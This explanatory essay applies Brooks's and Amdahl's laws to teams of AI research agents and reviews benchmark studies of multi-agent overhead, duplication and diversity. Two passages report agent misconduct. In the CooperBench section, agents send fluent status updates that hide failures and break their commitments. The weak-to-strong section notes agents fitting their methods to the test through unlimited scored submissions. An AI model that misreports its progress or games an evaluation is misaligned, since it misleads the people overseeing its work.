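# Coordination and management costs when many AI research agents work in parallel

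## What is Brooks's law, and which of its costs could apply to AI agents?

When several people work on one project, they spend some of their effort agreeing on goals, dividing the tasks, avoiding repeated work, combining their results and catching mistakes. This effort is the project's coordination cost, and software managers have known for decades that it is one reason large teams achieve less than expected. The same problem can arise with AI agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. One person can start fifty agents at once on a research problem, but a person or program then has to decide what each agent should do and how to interpret the fifty results. How much effort this takes depends on which causes of coordination cost in human teams also apply to agents.

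### The law and its causes

Brooks's law is the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, drew it from his years in charge of Operating System/360, an IBM project that employed over 1,000 people at its peak. He objected to the way managers estimated jobs in "man-months". Three people for four months cost as much as twelve people for one month, but Brooks argued that the two teams would not make equal progress, as managers had assumed they would.

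Brooks gave three reasons for his law. First, newcomers need training, and the people who already know the project have to stop work to teach them its technology, goals and plan. Each newcomer needs this training, so the effort rises in proportion to their number. Second, communication grows faster than that. If every worker has to coordinate with every other, a team of n people has n(n−1)/2 links, which makes 15 links for 6 people and 66 for 12. Third, some tasks can't be divided. A pregnancy takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it, and Brooks thought that much of debugging was also indivisible because its steps have to be done in sequence.

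Suppose, for illustration, that each pair of people in a team spends one hour a week coordinating, and that everyone works 40 hours a week. Each person then spends 5 hours a week on coordination in a team of 6, and 11 hours in a team of 12. A team of n people has n × (41 − n) hours a week left for other work, which is 210 hours for 6 people, 348 for 12 and 420 for 20. Adding a twenty-first person leaves the total at 420, and each person added after that reduces it.

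In Brooks's example, most of the harm from adding people to a late project comes from training them. Three people start a job of 12 person-months, which should take them four months, but the first quarter takes two months instead of one. If the planners misjudged only that quarter, 9 person-months of work remain with two months to go. Finishing on time would take 4.5 people, so the manager adds two. One of the original three spends the third month training them. The training takes three unplanned person-months, one from the trainer and two from the new people. The manager also has to divide the job into five parts instead of three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. At the end of the third month, more than 7 person-months of work remain for five people with one month left. The project finishes about as late as it would have with the original three.

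Brooks said he was "oversimplifying outrageously" when he stated the law. It applies only to adding people to a project that is already late, and it does not imply that a large team always does worse than a small one. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, narrowed it further. He argued that it holds only in a project's final phases, and that a month of training is absurdly long for a project only two months old. He had no measurements of training time, so on that point he and Brooks were both relying on their judgement as practitioners. His stronger argument is that software schedules are usually so optimistic that when a project adds people and still ends late, nobody can say how late it would have been without them.

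### The surgical team

Brooks rejected small teams as a solution because they were too slow. Operating System/360 probably took 5,000 person-years. He supposed that ten excellent programmers were each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and that having so few people to talk to made them another seven times as productive. They would still need 5,000 / (10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years. He wanted a few people to design a system and many to build it, and he found a way to do this in a proposal by the programmer Harlan Mills, who likened a programming team to a surgical team.

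In such a team one person, the surgeon, specifies, designs, writes, tests and documents the program. A copilot knows all the code and argues about the design with the surgeon, who can overrule the copilot. Eight others support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language. Nobody has to negotiate how parts of the design fit together, because the surgeon designs the whole program. If 200 people work in teams of ten, only the 20 surgeons have to coordinate. That makes 190 links between pairs of people, compared with 19,900 if all 200 had to coordinate with each other. Brooks added that one architect must still design the whole system from the top down. His evidence for the arrangement was thin, since it came from a single small trial, though the results were very good.

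Brooks learned from his own mistake on Operating System/360 what happens when a design lacks unity. The manager of ten architects wanted ten months to write the specifications, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers said his team could write them on time, and Brooks gave them the job because he didn't want to leave them idle. The specifications were still three months late, and they were much worse. He estimated that their lack of unity added a year to the debugging. A manager with hundreds of idle AI agents will also be tempted to give them design work to keep them busy.

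### Amdahl's law

Work that cannot be divided limits parallel computers just as it limits teams. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Amdahl argued against expecting large speed gains from machines with many processors. About 40% of executed instructions went to data-management housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share, but he thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel computer to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

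Amdahl made the argument in words. The formula that now bears his name is

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

where s is the share of the work that must happen in sequence and n is the number of workers. Take a job that would occupy one worker for 100 hours, with s = 0.1. Ten of those hours are sequential. Eight workers split the other 90 hours and finish them in 11.25, so the job takes 21.25 hours and runs about 4.7 times as fast. A hundred workers get it down to 10.9 hours. No number of workers gives a speedup of more than 10, because the ten sequential hours remain.

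The formula leaves out communication, so real teams will fall short of the upper limit it gives. Amdahl estimated the overhead of sharing in the simplest case, two processors with a common memory. They need about 2.2 times the hardware of one processor, with the extra 0.2 going to the switches between them, but deliver only about 1.8 times the performance because they compete for access to the memory.

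The formula also assumes a fixed job size, but a research group with more workers may prefer a bigger job to a quicker one. Suppose the sequential work takes a tenth of the schedule and doesn't grow with the job, and eight workers are all busy for the rest of the time. They get through 0.1 + 8 × 0.9 = 7.3 times as much as one worker would in the same period. Extra workers are therefore worth more to a laboratory that wants to test many ideas than to one that wants a single answer soon.

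It is hard to say how large s might be in practice, but Brooks's rule of thumb for software schedules allotted a third of the time to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. If agents wrote all the code instantly and nothing else changed, the project would finish only 1.2 times as fast.

### Four coordination tasks and two ways to pay

Brooks measured the work of coordination in people's time, since in 1975 only people could coordinate a project. AI agents can now do some of that work. For example, instead of a researcher reading fifty reports, another agent can read them and give the researcher a one-page summary. It therefore helps to consider which tasks make up coordination separately from whether a laboratory uses people's time or computation to do them.

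| Task | What it consists of | Paid in human time | Paid in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing | Choosing the goals, splitting them into tasks and correcting course | A researcher writes each agent's assignment | A lead agent writes the assignments |
| Deduplicating | Preventing or removing work that repeats what another worker has done | A researcher notices an overlap and stops one agent | Agents search a shared log before they start |
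| Integrating | Combining separately produced pieces into one consistent result | An engineer reconciles two versions of a program | An agent merges them and reruns the tests |
| Checking | Deciding whether a piece of work is correct and good enough to use | A researcher goes through the analysis | A second agent repeats it, or a program scores the result |

Coordinating and managing agents can take both human time, meaning hours of people's attention, and compute, meaning processor time and tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes). Orchestration means using software or a lead agent to assign tasks, pass information along and collect results. It shifts this work from people to compute.

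Compute that agents use for coordination is unavailable for experiments, but a laboratory with money can buy more fairly quickly. The supply of people who understand a project grows slowly. In the *Notes and References* to his book, Brooks cited an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain a staff increase of 30% a year. Faster growth strains the informal ties through which people keep each other informed.

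Many users face both kinds of cost at once. In O'Reilly's *The Mythical Agent-Month* (2026), a developer describes running several agents in parallel and building a tool, roborev, to supervise them continuously and check their work. The developer still finds a human expert essential for good results, but wonders how long that will last.

### Which causes carry over to agents

Commentators disagree about whether the law survives. Fortune (2026) claimed that AI repeals it, citing companies that invest heavily in AI models and see immediate returns in research and model capability. This is evidence about the effects of investment, but it leaves open whether adding a fiftieth agent helps the other forty-nine. *The Mythical Agent-Month* (Nielsen, 2026) quoted Jason Gorman, who writes about software development, for the opposite view that the lines of communication multiply whether the team members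 are human or AI. This is true of teams in which every member must coordinate with every other, but agents need not work in such teams. Considering each of Brooks's causes separately leads to more definite expectations, though these still need confirmation from experiments on agent teams.

Training should take much less human time. An agent can load written context, such as the project's plan, code and earlier results, much faster than a new colleague could learn it, and fifty copies can load the same text without anyone stopping work to teach them. The compute required still rises in proportion to the number of workers, as Brooks's training effort did. If the briefing is 100,000 tokens long, fifty agents read 5 million tokens before starting work. In *Self-Defining Systems*, Anderson, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) expect a workforce of agents to expand, in theory, almost as fast as compute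 becomes available, whereas human engineering capacity grows more slowly than headcount. This depends, they say, on developers finding equally scalable ways to make up for the agents' weaknesses. They compare current agents to tireless but somewhat clueless junior developers, whose errors a company limits by giving them small and simple assignments. Somebody has to divide the work into those assignments, so directing the agents may take up part of the time a laboratory saves on training.

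The saving also depends on how much of a project's knowledge is written down. McConnell observed that good documentation makes newcomers easier to train and tasks easier to divide, which favours agents. But in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) described watching perhaps half a dozen projects move from one laboratory to another. Each time the new team in effect started again, despite having good documents, advanced designs and some people from the old team. He blamed the break-up of a team that had grown together, which may have no equivalent among agents. The documents may also have lacked something the old team knew, and agents would lack that knowledge too.

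Links between agents can take little effort to maintain, and some work needs none. If a task is machine-checkable (a program can score the result without human judgement), a hundred agents can attempt it separately and the program can keep the best attempt. Where the parts of a job depend on each other, communication can go through a lead. A group of 12 then has 11 links instead of the 66 needed to connect every pair, but the lead has to handle all 11, which takes human time if the lead is a person.

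Brooks wrote in 1995, in *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, that the whole purpose of organization is to reduce the communication a project needs. But on his own earlier project, Operating System/360, every programmer received the complete project workbook, which was about five feet thick within six months, and filing the daily changes took a significant part of each workday. The computer scientist David Parnas held that programmers should see only the interfaces of other people's parts, meaning the agreed points at which the parts connect. Brooks called relying on this a recipe for disaster in 1975, but conceded twenty years later that Parnas had been right. Agents can work behind such interfaces as well as people can, if someone has put them in the right places. Choosing those places is easier in software than in research, where one group's surprising result can change what is worth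 trying everywhere else.

In *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks listed three ways in which extra people increase the total effort: the work and disruption of dividing the job again, training, and communication. A manager who goes from five agents to fifty in the middle of a job also has to divide it again, and the agents' ability to read quickly does not supply a good division.

Some work has to be done in sequence, even by AI agents. If an experiment takes a week to run and its result determines the next experiment, fifty agents wait the week just as one would. They can try several possible next steps in advance, but most of that work will be discarded. Faster agents help because they shorten the sequential steps. Amdahl drew a similar conclusion about computers, that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much. If a researcher takes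 a day to approve each step before the agents may begin the next, that day also counts towards s, and adding agents will not shorten it.

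## Do teams of AI agents lose effort to coordination among themselves?

Some computer scientists hope that teams of AI agents can escape the limits Brooks saw in human teams. Anderson and colleagues call this prospect "scalable agency". They argue that, with enough compute, agents could explore thousands of possible system designs in parallel. Engineers now take months or years to adapt a data centre's software to new hardware, and Anderson and colleagues want to reduce that to days or weeks.

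Exploring different designs suits a large workforce because agents can do it without contacting each other. But the project needs one design at the end. Anderson and colleagues expect most of the candidates to be invalid. They treat rejecting bad candidates quickly without human help, and keeping decisions consistent as the number of agents grows and shrinks, as open research problems. The short *Research Agenda* of their project, Self-Defining Systems, also lists early rejection and changing numbers of agents as topics. Checking and directing agents are coordination work, so the claim amounts to saying that agents could avoid Brooks's law if someone found a way to coordinate them with little effort.

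Their early results come from a much smaller project, in which AI coding assistants built two programs that run a language model on a graphics chip. The first took 35 days and ran at about 1,700 tokens per second, close to an existing program's 1,760. The second took 2 days and reached 1,200. By then, an agent had written down how to fix past deployment failures, which cut deployment from about 90 minutes of debugging with a person's help to about 6 minutes with no help. This supports the idea that training agents takes little effort when they have written context. The case study isn't evidence about a thousand agents, because it doesn't compare teams of different sizes, and people still set the goals, divided the architecture and designed the tests.

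### Teams against single agents

The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, both as single agents and in four kinds of team. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, leaving 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and limit on computation. In the table, a turn is one step in which an agent reasons and responds, and averages cover all six benchmarks.

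| Arrangement | How the agents work | Turns per task | Extra turns | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything in sequence | 7.2 | none | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work without contact, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | All agents debate with each other in rounds until they agree | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
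| Centralized | A lead agent divides the task, checks the workers' results and combines them | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs the workers, who also exchange some messages directly | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues call the extra turns a team takes, compared with a single agent, coordination overhead. On average, a decentralized team took more than three times as many turns as one agent and solved about one more task in a hundred. A hybrid team took six times as many turns as one agent and solved slightly fewer tasks.

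It is less clear how many tokens these teams use. Kim and colleagues report that all arrangements had matching token budgets, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. But they also report that hybrid teams had only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents. Since the two had nearly the same success rate, the hybrid teams must have used about five times as many tokens for that to be true. Perhaps the study matched the token limit, and the single agents often stopped well short of it. Turn counts are therefore a safer measure of the overhead than token counts.

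The results also vary greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the single agents' success rate on each benchmark and the highest and lowest changes the study reports for teams. The changes are relative, so a rise of 80.8% from 34.9% means the teams solved 63.1% of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Highest change | Lowest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
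| Finance-Agent | Work of an entry-level financial analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many websites | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench | Common business tasks, with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Administration, security and machine-learning jobs on a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
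| SWE-bench Verified | Resolving reported problems in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The records of individual runs suggest why the results for finance and crafting differed so much. For a question about a company, one worker could read the news and regulatory material, another the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations. The lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent had to do this work in sequence and covered less material. In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent crafted a wall in three turns. It looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two assignments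 were unnecessary, since looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could see the inventory.

The crafting result is close to what Amdahl's law predicts for work that must happen in sequence, except that the extra agents made the result worse, whereas Amdahl's formula assumes they would be idle. Kim and colleagues attribute the harm to the limit on computation. Messages used up some of the compute that a single agent could have spent on reasoning, and a message also contains less than the full history that a single agent keeps. A laboratory that gave its teams more compute would presumably lose less quality but spend more money.

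Research includes both tasks that can be divided among agents and tasks that must be done in sequence. A literature survey or a set of independent experiments can be divided much as the financial questions were. Finding out why a training run failed is more like crafting the wall, because each test depends on the result of the last. None of the six benchmarks covers a whole research project, so a laboratory can't use them to work out how much of its work is of each kind.

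### What happens to errors

Kim and colleagues used the records of the agents' runs to estimate "error amplification", which they define as the extra computation that results from coordination failures. The figure was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for teams with a lead agent. It does not measure how many times more mistakes a team made than a single agent.

The difference was much smaller in finished work. Independent teams failed 63% of their tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralized teams failed about as often as single agents. Oddly, teams whose members never coordinate scored worst on a measure of coordination failure. When Kim and colleagues controlled for their other measurements, they detected no effect of error amplification on success.

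The evidence is better for the narrower claim that a lead agent catches certain mistakes. One such mistake, leaving out a fact that the agents had established earlier, occurred at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralized ones. Teams also made errors that a single agent cannot make, such as agents misreading each other's messages or disagreeing about who had which task. These coordination failures occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized ones and 12.4% in hybrid ones, where workers answered to a lead and also dealt with each other.

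These categories build on an earlier classification by Cemri and colleagues. According to Kim and colleagues, it identified 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. The failures fall into three groups: poor specification of the task, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification, which correspond roughly to directing, integrating and checking. So a laboratory that makes communication between its agents faster or cheaper would still face failures in the first and third groups.

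### When one agent is good enough

Kim and colleagues also found that teams have little to offer once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks. The figure comes from a regression, a statistical model that relates the success rate in each of the 260 combinations to features of the model, the task and the team. In it, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that point extra agents help on average, and above it they do harm.

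The threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number in the formula runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which would move the break-even point from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passes their strictest test is the one for the single agent's success rate on its own. Its positive sign means only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for a team. After accounting for similarities among results on the same benchmark, they described the term that produces the threshold as a directional pattern and no longer as a confirmed effect.

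The 45% rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. On WorkBench, however, single agents solved 62.9% of the tasks and decentralized teams still did slightly better. It seems safest to treat 45% as a rough threshold above which a team has little room to improve on a single agent. If that is right, better models will make teams unnecessary for many of today's tasks, and teams will be worth using for tasks that one agent usually fails and that divide well.

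The regression predicts results only moderately well. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation among results that were not used to fit it. A much simpler version, using only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The regression is more useful for choosing between arrangements. It picked the best one in 87% of the cases held back for testing, compared with 54% for a version based on capability alone and 20% expected from guessing.

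Overhead itself has a coefficient of 0.011, with a confidence interval from −0.033 to 0.056, so the study can't distinguish its direct effect from zero. This doesn't show that overhead is harmless, because Kim and colleagues applied one overhead figure per arrangement to all six benchmarks. The regression therefore couldn't show whether a team that needed unusually many messages for a particular task did worse on it. The study establishes that teams take many more turns, but whether those turns improve results depends mostly on how well the task divides.

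### When agents edit the same code

An agent working on a financial question can be useful without knowing what the other agents are writing, but two agents changing the same program need to know, because their changes have to work together. *CooperBench* (2026), a study by Hao Zhu, Diyi Yang and colleagues at Stanford University, compares two agents cooperating in this situation with a single agent that has the same total workload, and finds that the pair does much worse.

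*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an account from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes the benchmark, which has more than 650 tasks from real software projects in four programming languages. Each of the two agents can edit code, run commands and message its partner in real time. When they finish, the researchers merge their changes and test the result. According to Yang, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share the work. The loss was greatest on tasks of medium difficulty, where the researchers had expected a partner to help most.

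Messages between the agents made almost no difference, though the researchers had also expected them to help. The agents needed to agree on what changes the program needed and on where in the files each would make its own, but they confused the two. In one exchange, the first agent warned its partner that their versions would conflict if the partner added a certain section heading together with the first agent's addition. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and went ahead. The resulting designs were incompatible. In other cases, agents sent repetitive progress reports, left direct questions unanswered or did not do what they had promised.

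Such messages can also mislead a person supervising the agents. A log of fluent, courteous updates looks like good teamwork, but Zhu found that the agents' fluency often hid failures he had expected it to prevent. A supervisor would learn more by merging the two versions early and running the tests. Stanford HAI's list of possible remedies includes more frequent checks of this kind, ways to verify that an agent has kept its commitments, and training that rewards agents for coordinating well. The researchers don't believe better prompts would be enough.

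An ordinary project would probably lose less than half its agents' capability to coordination, because the researchers chose tasks in which the two agents' changes were likely to conflict. An experienced manager would try to avoid dividing work that way, or would give both changes to one agent. The pairs also had no lead to settle disagreements. On SWE-bench Verified, where a team produces one solution to one reported problem, Kim and colleagues' teams did only 2% to 15% worse than a single agent. Together, the two results suggest that dividing software work hurts performance most when agents must merge separate changes to closely connected code.

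In research, the equivalent of a merge conflict may be harder to see. If two agents prepare the same dataset differently, both can finish their analyses without any program reporting an error. The inconsistency shows up only if someone compares the two results.

### How many agents to use

Brooks's count of the links between pairs of people grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grows somewhat more slowly than that, but still faster than the number of agents. They fitted the formula

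turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. It gives about 24 turns for 3 agents and 157 for 10, or 8 turns per agent in the smaller team and 16 in the larger. They fitted it to averages for teams of up to four agents, so the figure for ten is an extrapolation. The way a team is organized can matter as much as its size. With three agents each, independent teams averaged 11.4 turns and decentralized ones 26.1.

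Another test used teams of up to nine agents with two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weaker model, did best with seven agents and worse with more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralized teams gained little beyond five agents. This fits the idea that better agents need smaller teams, though two models are limited evidence.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop, a library system and a tool for booking cinema tickets. They kept the instructions, settings and roles the same. The roles included a product manager, a system architect, engineers and a project manager. For each team size, they divided the total number of tokens by the number of agents. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents for seven of the applications and at six for the cinema booking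 tool. They call this the optimal team size.

The total number of tokens, however, rose with every increase in team size, and all the teams were building the same applications. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a team of n agents uses

64,000 + 10,000n + 1,000n²

tokens on a job. The first term is work that the team does once whatever its size, such as writing the specification. The second is each agent's own briefing, and the third is communication, which grows like Brooks's pairs. One agent then uses 75,000 tokens. Eight use 208,000 in total, or 26,000 each, and 32 use about 1.4 million, or 44,000 each. The cost per agent is lowest with eight agents, although eight agents cost nearly three times as much as one for the same job.

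The average number of tokens per agent falls at first only because the tokens needed regardless of team size are divided among more agents. It would fall even if the added agents contributed nothing, and would fall further if they sat nearly idle. We would need to know how good the applications were and how long they took to build to find the best team size, and Wu and colleagues did not report either for teams of different sizes. Their experiment shows that tokens per agent start to rise again in larger teams, as one would expect if coordination were taking more tokens, but not that eight agents build a better application than one or build it sooner.

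### A surgical team of agents

Their second experiment tests a remedy based on Brooks's surgical team. In the Surgical Team Model, a coordinator divides the job among specialists, passes them the results they need and combines their work. Specialists contact each other directly only where their tasks require it, which keeps the number of links between agents low.

This only partly resembles Brooks's proposal, because the coordinator, unlike his surgeon, hands the design and coding to specialists. It works more like an ordinary project manager, so the program may lack the unity that Brooks wanted from a single mind.

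Wu and colleagues compared the Surgical Team Model with two existing systems on five web applications. The first was MetaGPT, which gives agents the roles of a software company. The Surgical Team Model completed an average of 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT. But it used four times as many tokens (about 7,600 against 1,900) and took 136 seconds, compared with MetaGPT's 24. It also made fewer calls to the agents (10 against 15), so fewer calls did not mean fewer tokens or less time.

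The comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is better evidence about coordination, because Claude Code served as the single-agent alternative. The Surgical Team Model completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code 82.0%, with about the same number of tokens and exactly the same number of calls. The team took longer, averaging 215 seconds to Claude Code's 160. Most of that gap comes from one application, an inventory system that took the team 463 seconds and Claude Code 225. On the other four applications, the team was about 6% slower.

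The average token counts are probably too low. For the inventory system, the results list 1,174 tokens for both the team and Claude Code, yet Claude Code reportedly produced 1,070 lines of working code, and about one token per line is not plausible. With only five applications, a difference of under four percentage points in completion could be due to chance. The team performed about as well as one agent and was somewhat slower. Wu and colleagues did not vary the team's size, so the benefit of having few links in a large team remains a prediction.

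A team's coordinator may not need to be its best member. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralized teams on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, teams with strong workers did better than teams with a strong coordinator. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong workers succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 32% for a team made up entirely of strong models. Choosing what to investigate in an open research problem is harder than dividing up a search, so a weak coordinator might do much more damage there.

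### Longer projects and the manager's time

The most capable models Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Much stronger ones have appeared since. Stronger models could coordinate better, for example by keeping the promises that the agents in *CooperBench* broke, but they also succeed more often alone, which leaves less for a team to add. The tests don't show which effect is larger on difficult research.

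The tasks were also short. A single agent averaged about seven turns in one study, and the web applications in the other took a few minutes. Briefing three agents on a three-step job takes more effort than doing the job, but the same briefing would be a small part of a week's work. However, agents that work separately for a week have more time to develop different ideas of the project. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the agents' information about their environment overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. Experiments lasting minutes might therefore overstate the effort of starting a team and understate the effort of keeping it coordinated.

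None of these experiments measured how much of a manager's time a team takes. The experimenters wrote the tasks and chose the arrangements beforehand, and they counted turns, tokens and seconds. The closest measure of human effort is the 90 minutes of assisted debugging that Anderson and colleagues eliminated on a single part of one project. A centralized team that needs almost four times as many turns could still be worth using if its lead agent saves a researcher an hour of combining reports. Independent agents have the lowest overhead of the four kinds of team, but they could be the least efficient overall if they leave that researcher with several incompatible answers to reconcile.

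## Do parallel AI researchers repeat each other's work, and who steers them apart?

Agents that work without contact can give a researcher several incompatible answers, or the same answer several times. Repetition does little harm in production work. If a hundred agents answer a hundred customers' letters in the same way, every customer still gets an answer. But in research, a second agent that finds that a training method works only confirms the first agent's result.

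Repeating an experiment can help confirm its result. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of agents that reruns an experiment whenever an improvement is small enough to be noise. The rerun uses a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. One deliberate rerun is usually enough. If eight agents happen to repeat a ninth agent's experiment, the laboratory gets eight confirmations when it could have tested eight other ideas.

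### Why copies propose the same ideas

Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its answers. If the copies also receive similar prompts, each is about as likely as the others to choose any given idea for its next step. Chance makes their choices differ a little, but if one copy is likely to choose an idea, the others are too.

Suppose nine agents each pick one of eleven approaches to a problem. If every approach is equally likely, they will cover about six on average. If one approach has a 60% chance and the other ten have 4% each, they will cover only about four, and more than half of the agents will work on the favourite.

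Experiments on simpler tasks show the same tendency. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of new product ideas, diversity fell sharply when independent sessions of a language model each produced a single idea. A session that writes a long list can avoid repeating itself, but a fresh session can't see the others' ideas. Research agents started separately with the same prompt are in a similar position. Giving the sessions different personas and design constraints raised diversity significantly, though people working without AI still produced the most varied ideas.

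Another remedy would be to mix models from different developers. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that a community of different models would explore more widely than any single one. It would not have the personal friction of a diverse group of people, so the added burden would be mostly computational and often negligible. The wider exploration depends on the models being different enough, and some evidence suggests they are not. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each gave 50 responses to each open-ended request. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight models on average. If each model answered in its own distinct way, all 50 would have come from one model.

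Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the measured similarity between answers arises because any two answers to the same request will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests do. This doesn't explain all of the similarity, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably raises diversity.

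Agents may also agree on which results are promising. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, especially if they are related or accurate. In one dataset, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. If two agents wrongly believe that an approach is hopeless, both will avoid it, and a third agent asked for a second opinion may well agree with them.

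### Nine agents on one open problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested these expectations on real research. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

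The teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student one with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to learn which of two chat responses was better, using labels from the teacher, which was often wrong. Wen and colleagues measured success as the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the same student achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scored 60%, the best score was 80%, and the student reached 65%, the PGR would be 0.25.

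Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a separate computing environment. It could read and post findings on a shared forum and exchange code with the other agents through a common store. The researchers kept the correct labels outside the sandboxes, on a remote server. An agent sent its student's predictions to this server and received a PGR score. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed the experiments and decided what to do next.

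Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. They worked for about 800 agent-hours, which cost roughly $18,000 in compute and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. They had much more working time than the researchers, since 800 hours is a hundred eight-hour days and the two people had a week. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test questions.

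The gain was partly real, because some of it carried over to other data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code.

### Different starting points

For the 0.97 result, the researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction. They suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and that another change how much weight the training gave to different examples. A team of nine agents without these suggestions progressed more slowly and finished at almost three times the human baseline, which implies a PGR a little under 0.7.

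To see whether the agents were pursuing the same ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families of methods. They then calculated the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the agents were spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents on nine different families give 3.2 bits. Six on one family and three on another give 0.9, and nine on the same family give zero. Without starting directions, the agents soon crowded into a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Wen and colleagues call this "entropy collapse". The directed team avoided it.

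The agents could read each other's findings on the forum in the normal set-up, but this evidently did not stop them from pursuing similar ideas. It might even have encouraged the overlap, because an agent that sees another agent's high score has a reason to try the same thing. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studied agents generating research ideas, describes a related tension between exploring unverified paths and converging on a consensus that only looks rigorous.

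Writing nine short prompts took very little human time, and PGR was roughly 0.3 higher with them. But Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck. The reason the directions helped is also unclear. They came from researchers who knew the problem, so they may have pointed to good approaches as well as different ones. A third team with nine randomly chosen directions would have separated these explanations.

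### How specific the directions should be

More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. In smaller trials during development, Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed workflow: propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, run a quick test, train the model, analyse the results and repeat. Agents with no workflow did better. When an idea rested on an uncertain assumption, they tested the assumption with a small experiment first, while agents following the workflow went on to full training.

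The researchers also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which led to much worse results. The pool was heavily weighted towards a few approaches, again including self-training, and more sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed in practice, and agents committed to them wasted compute they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad signs.

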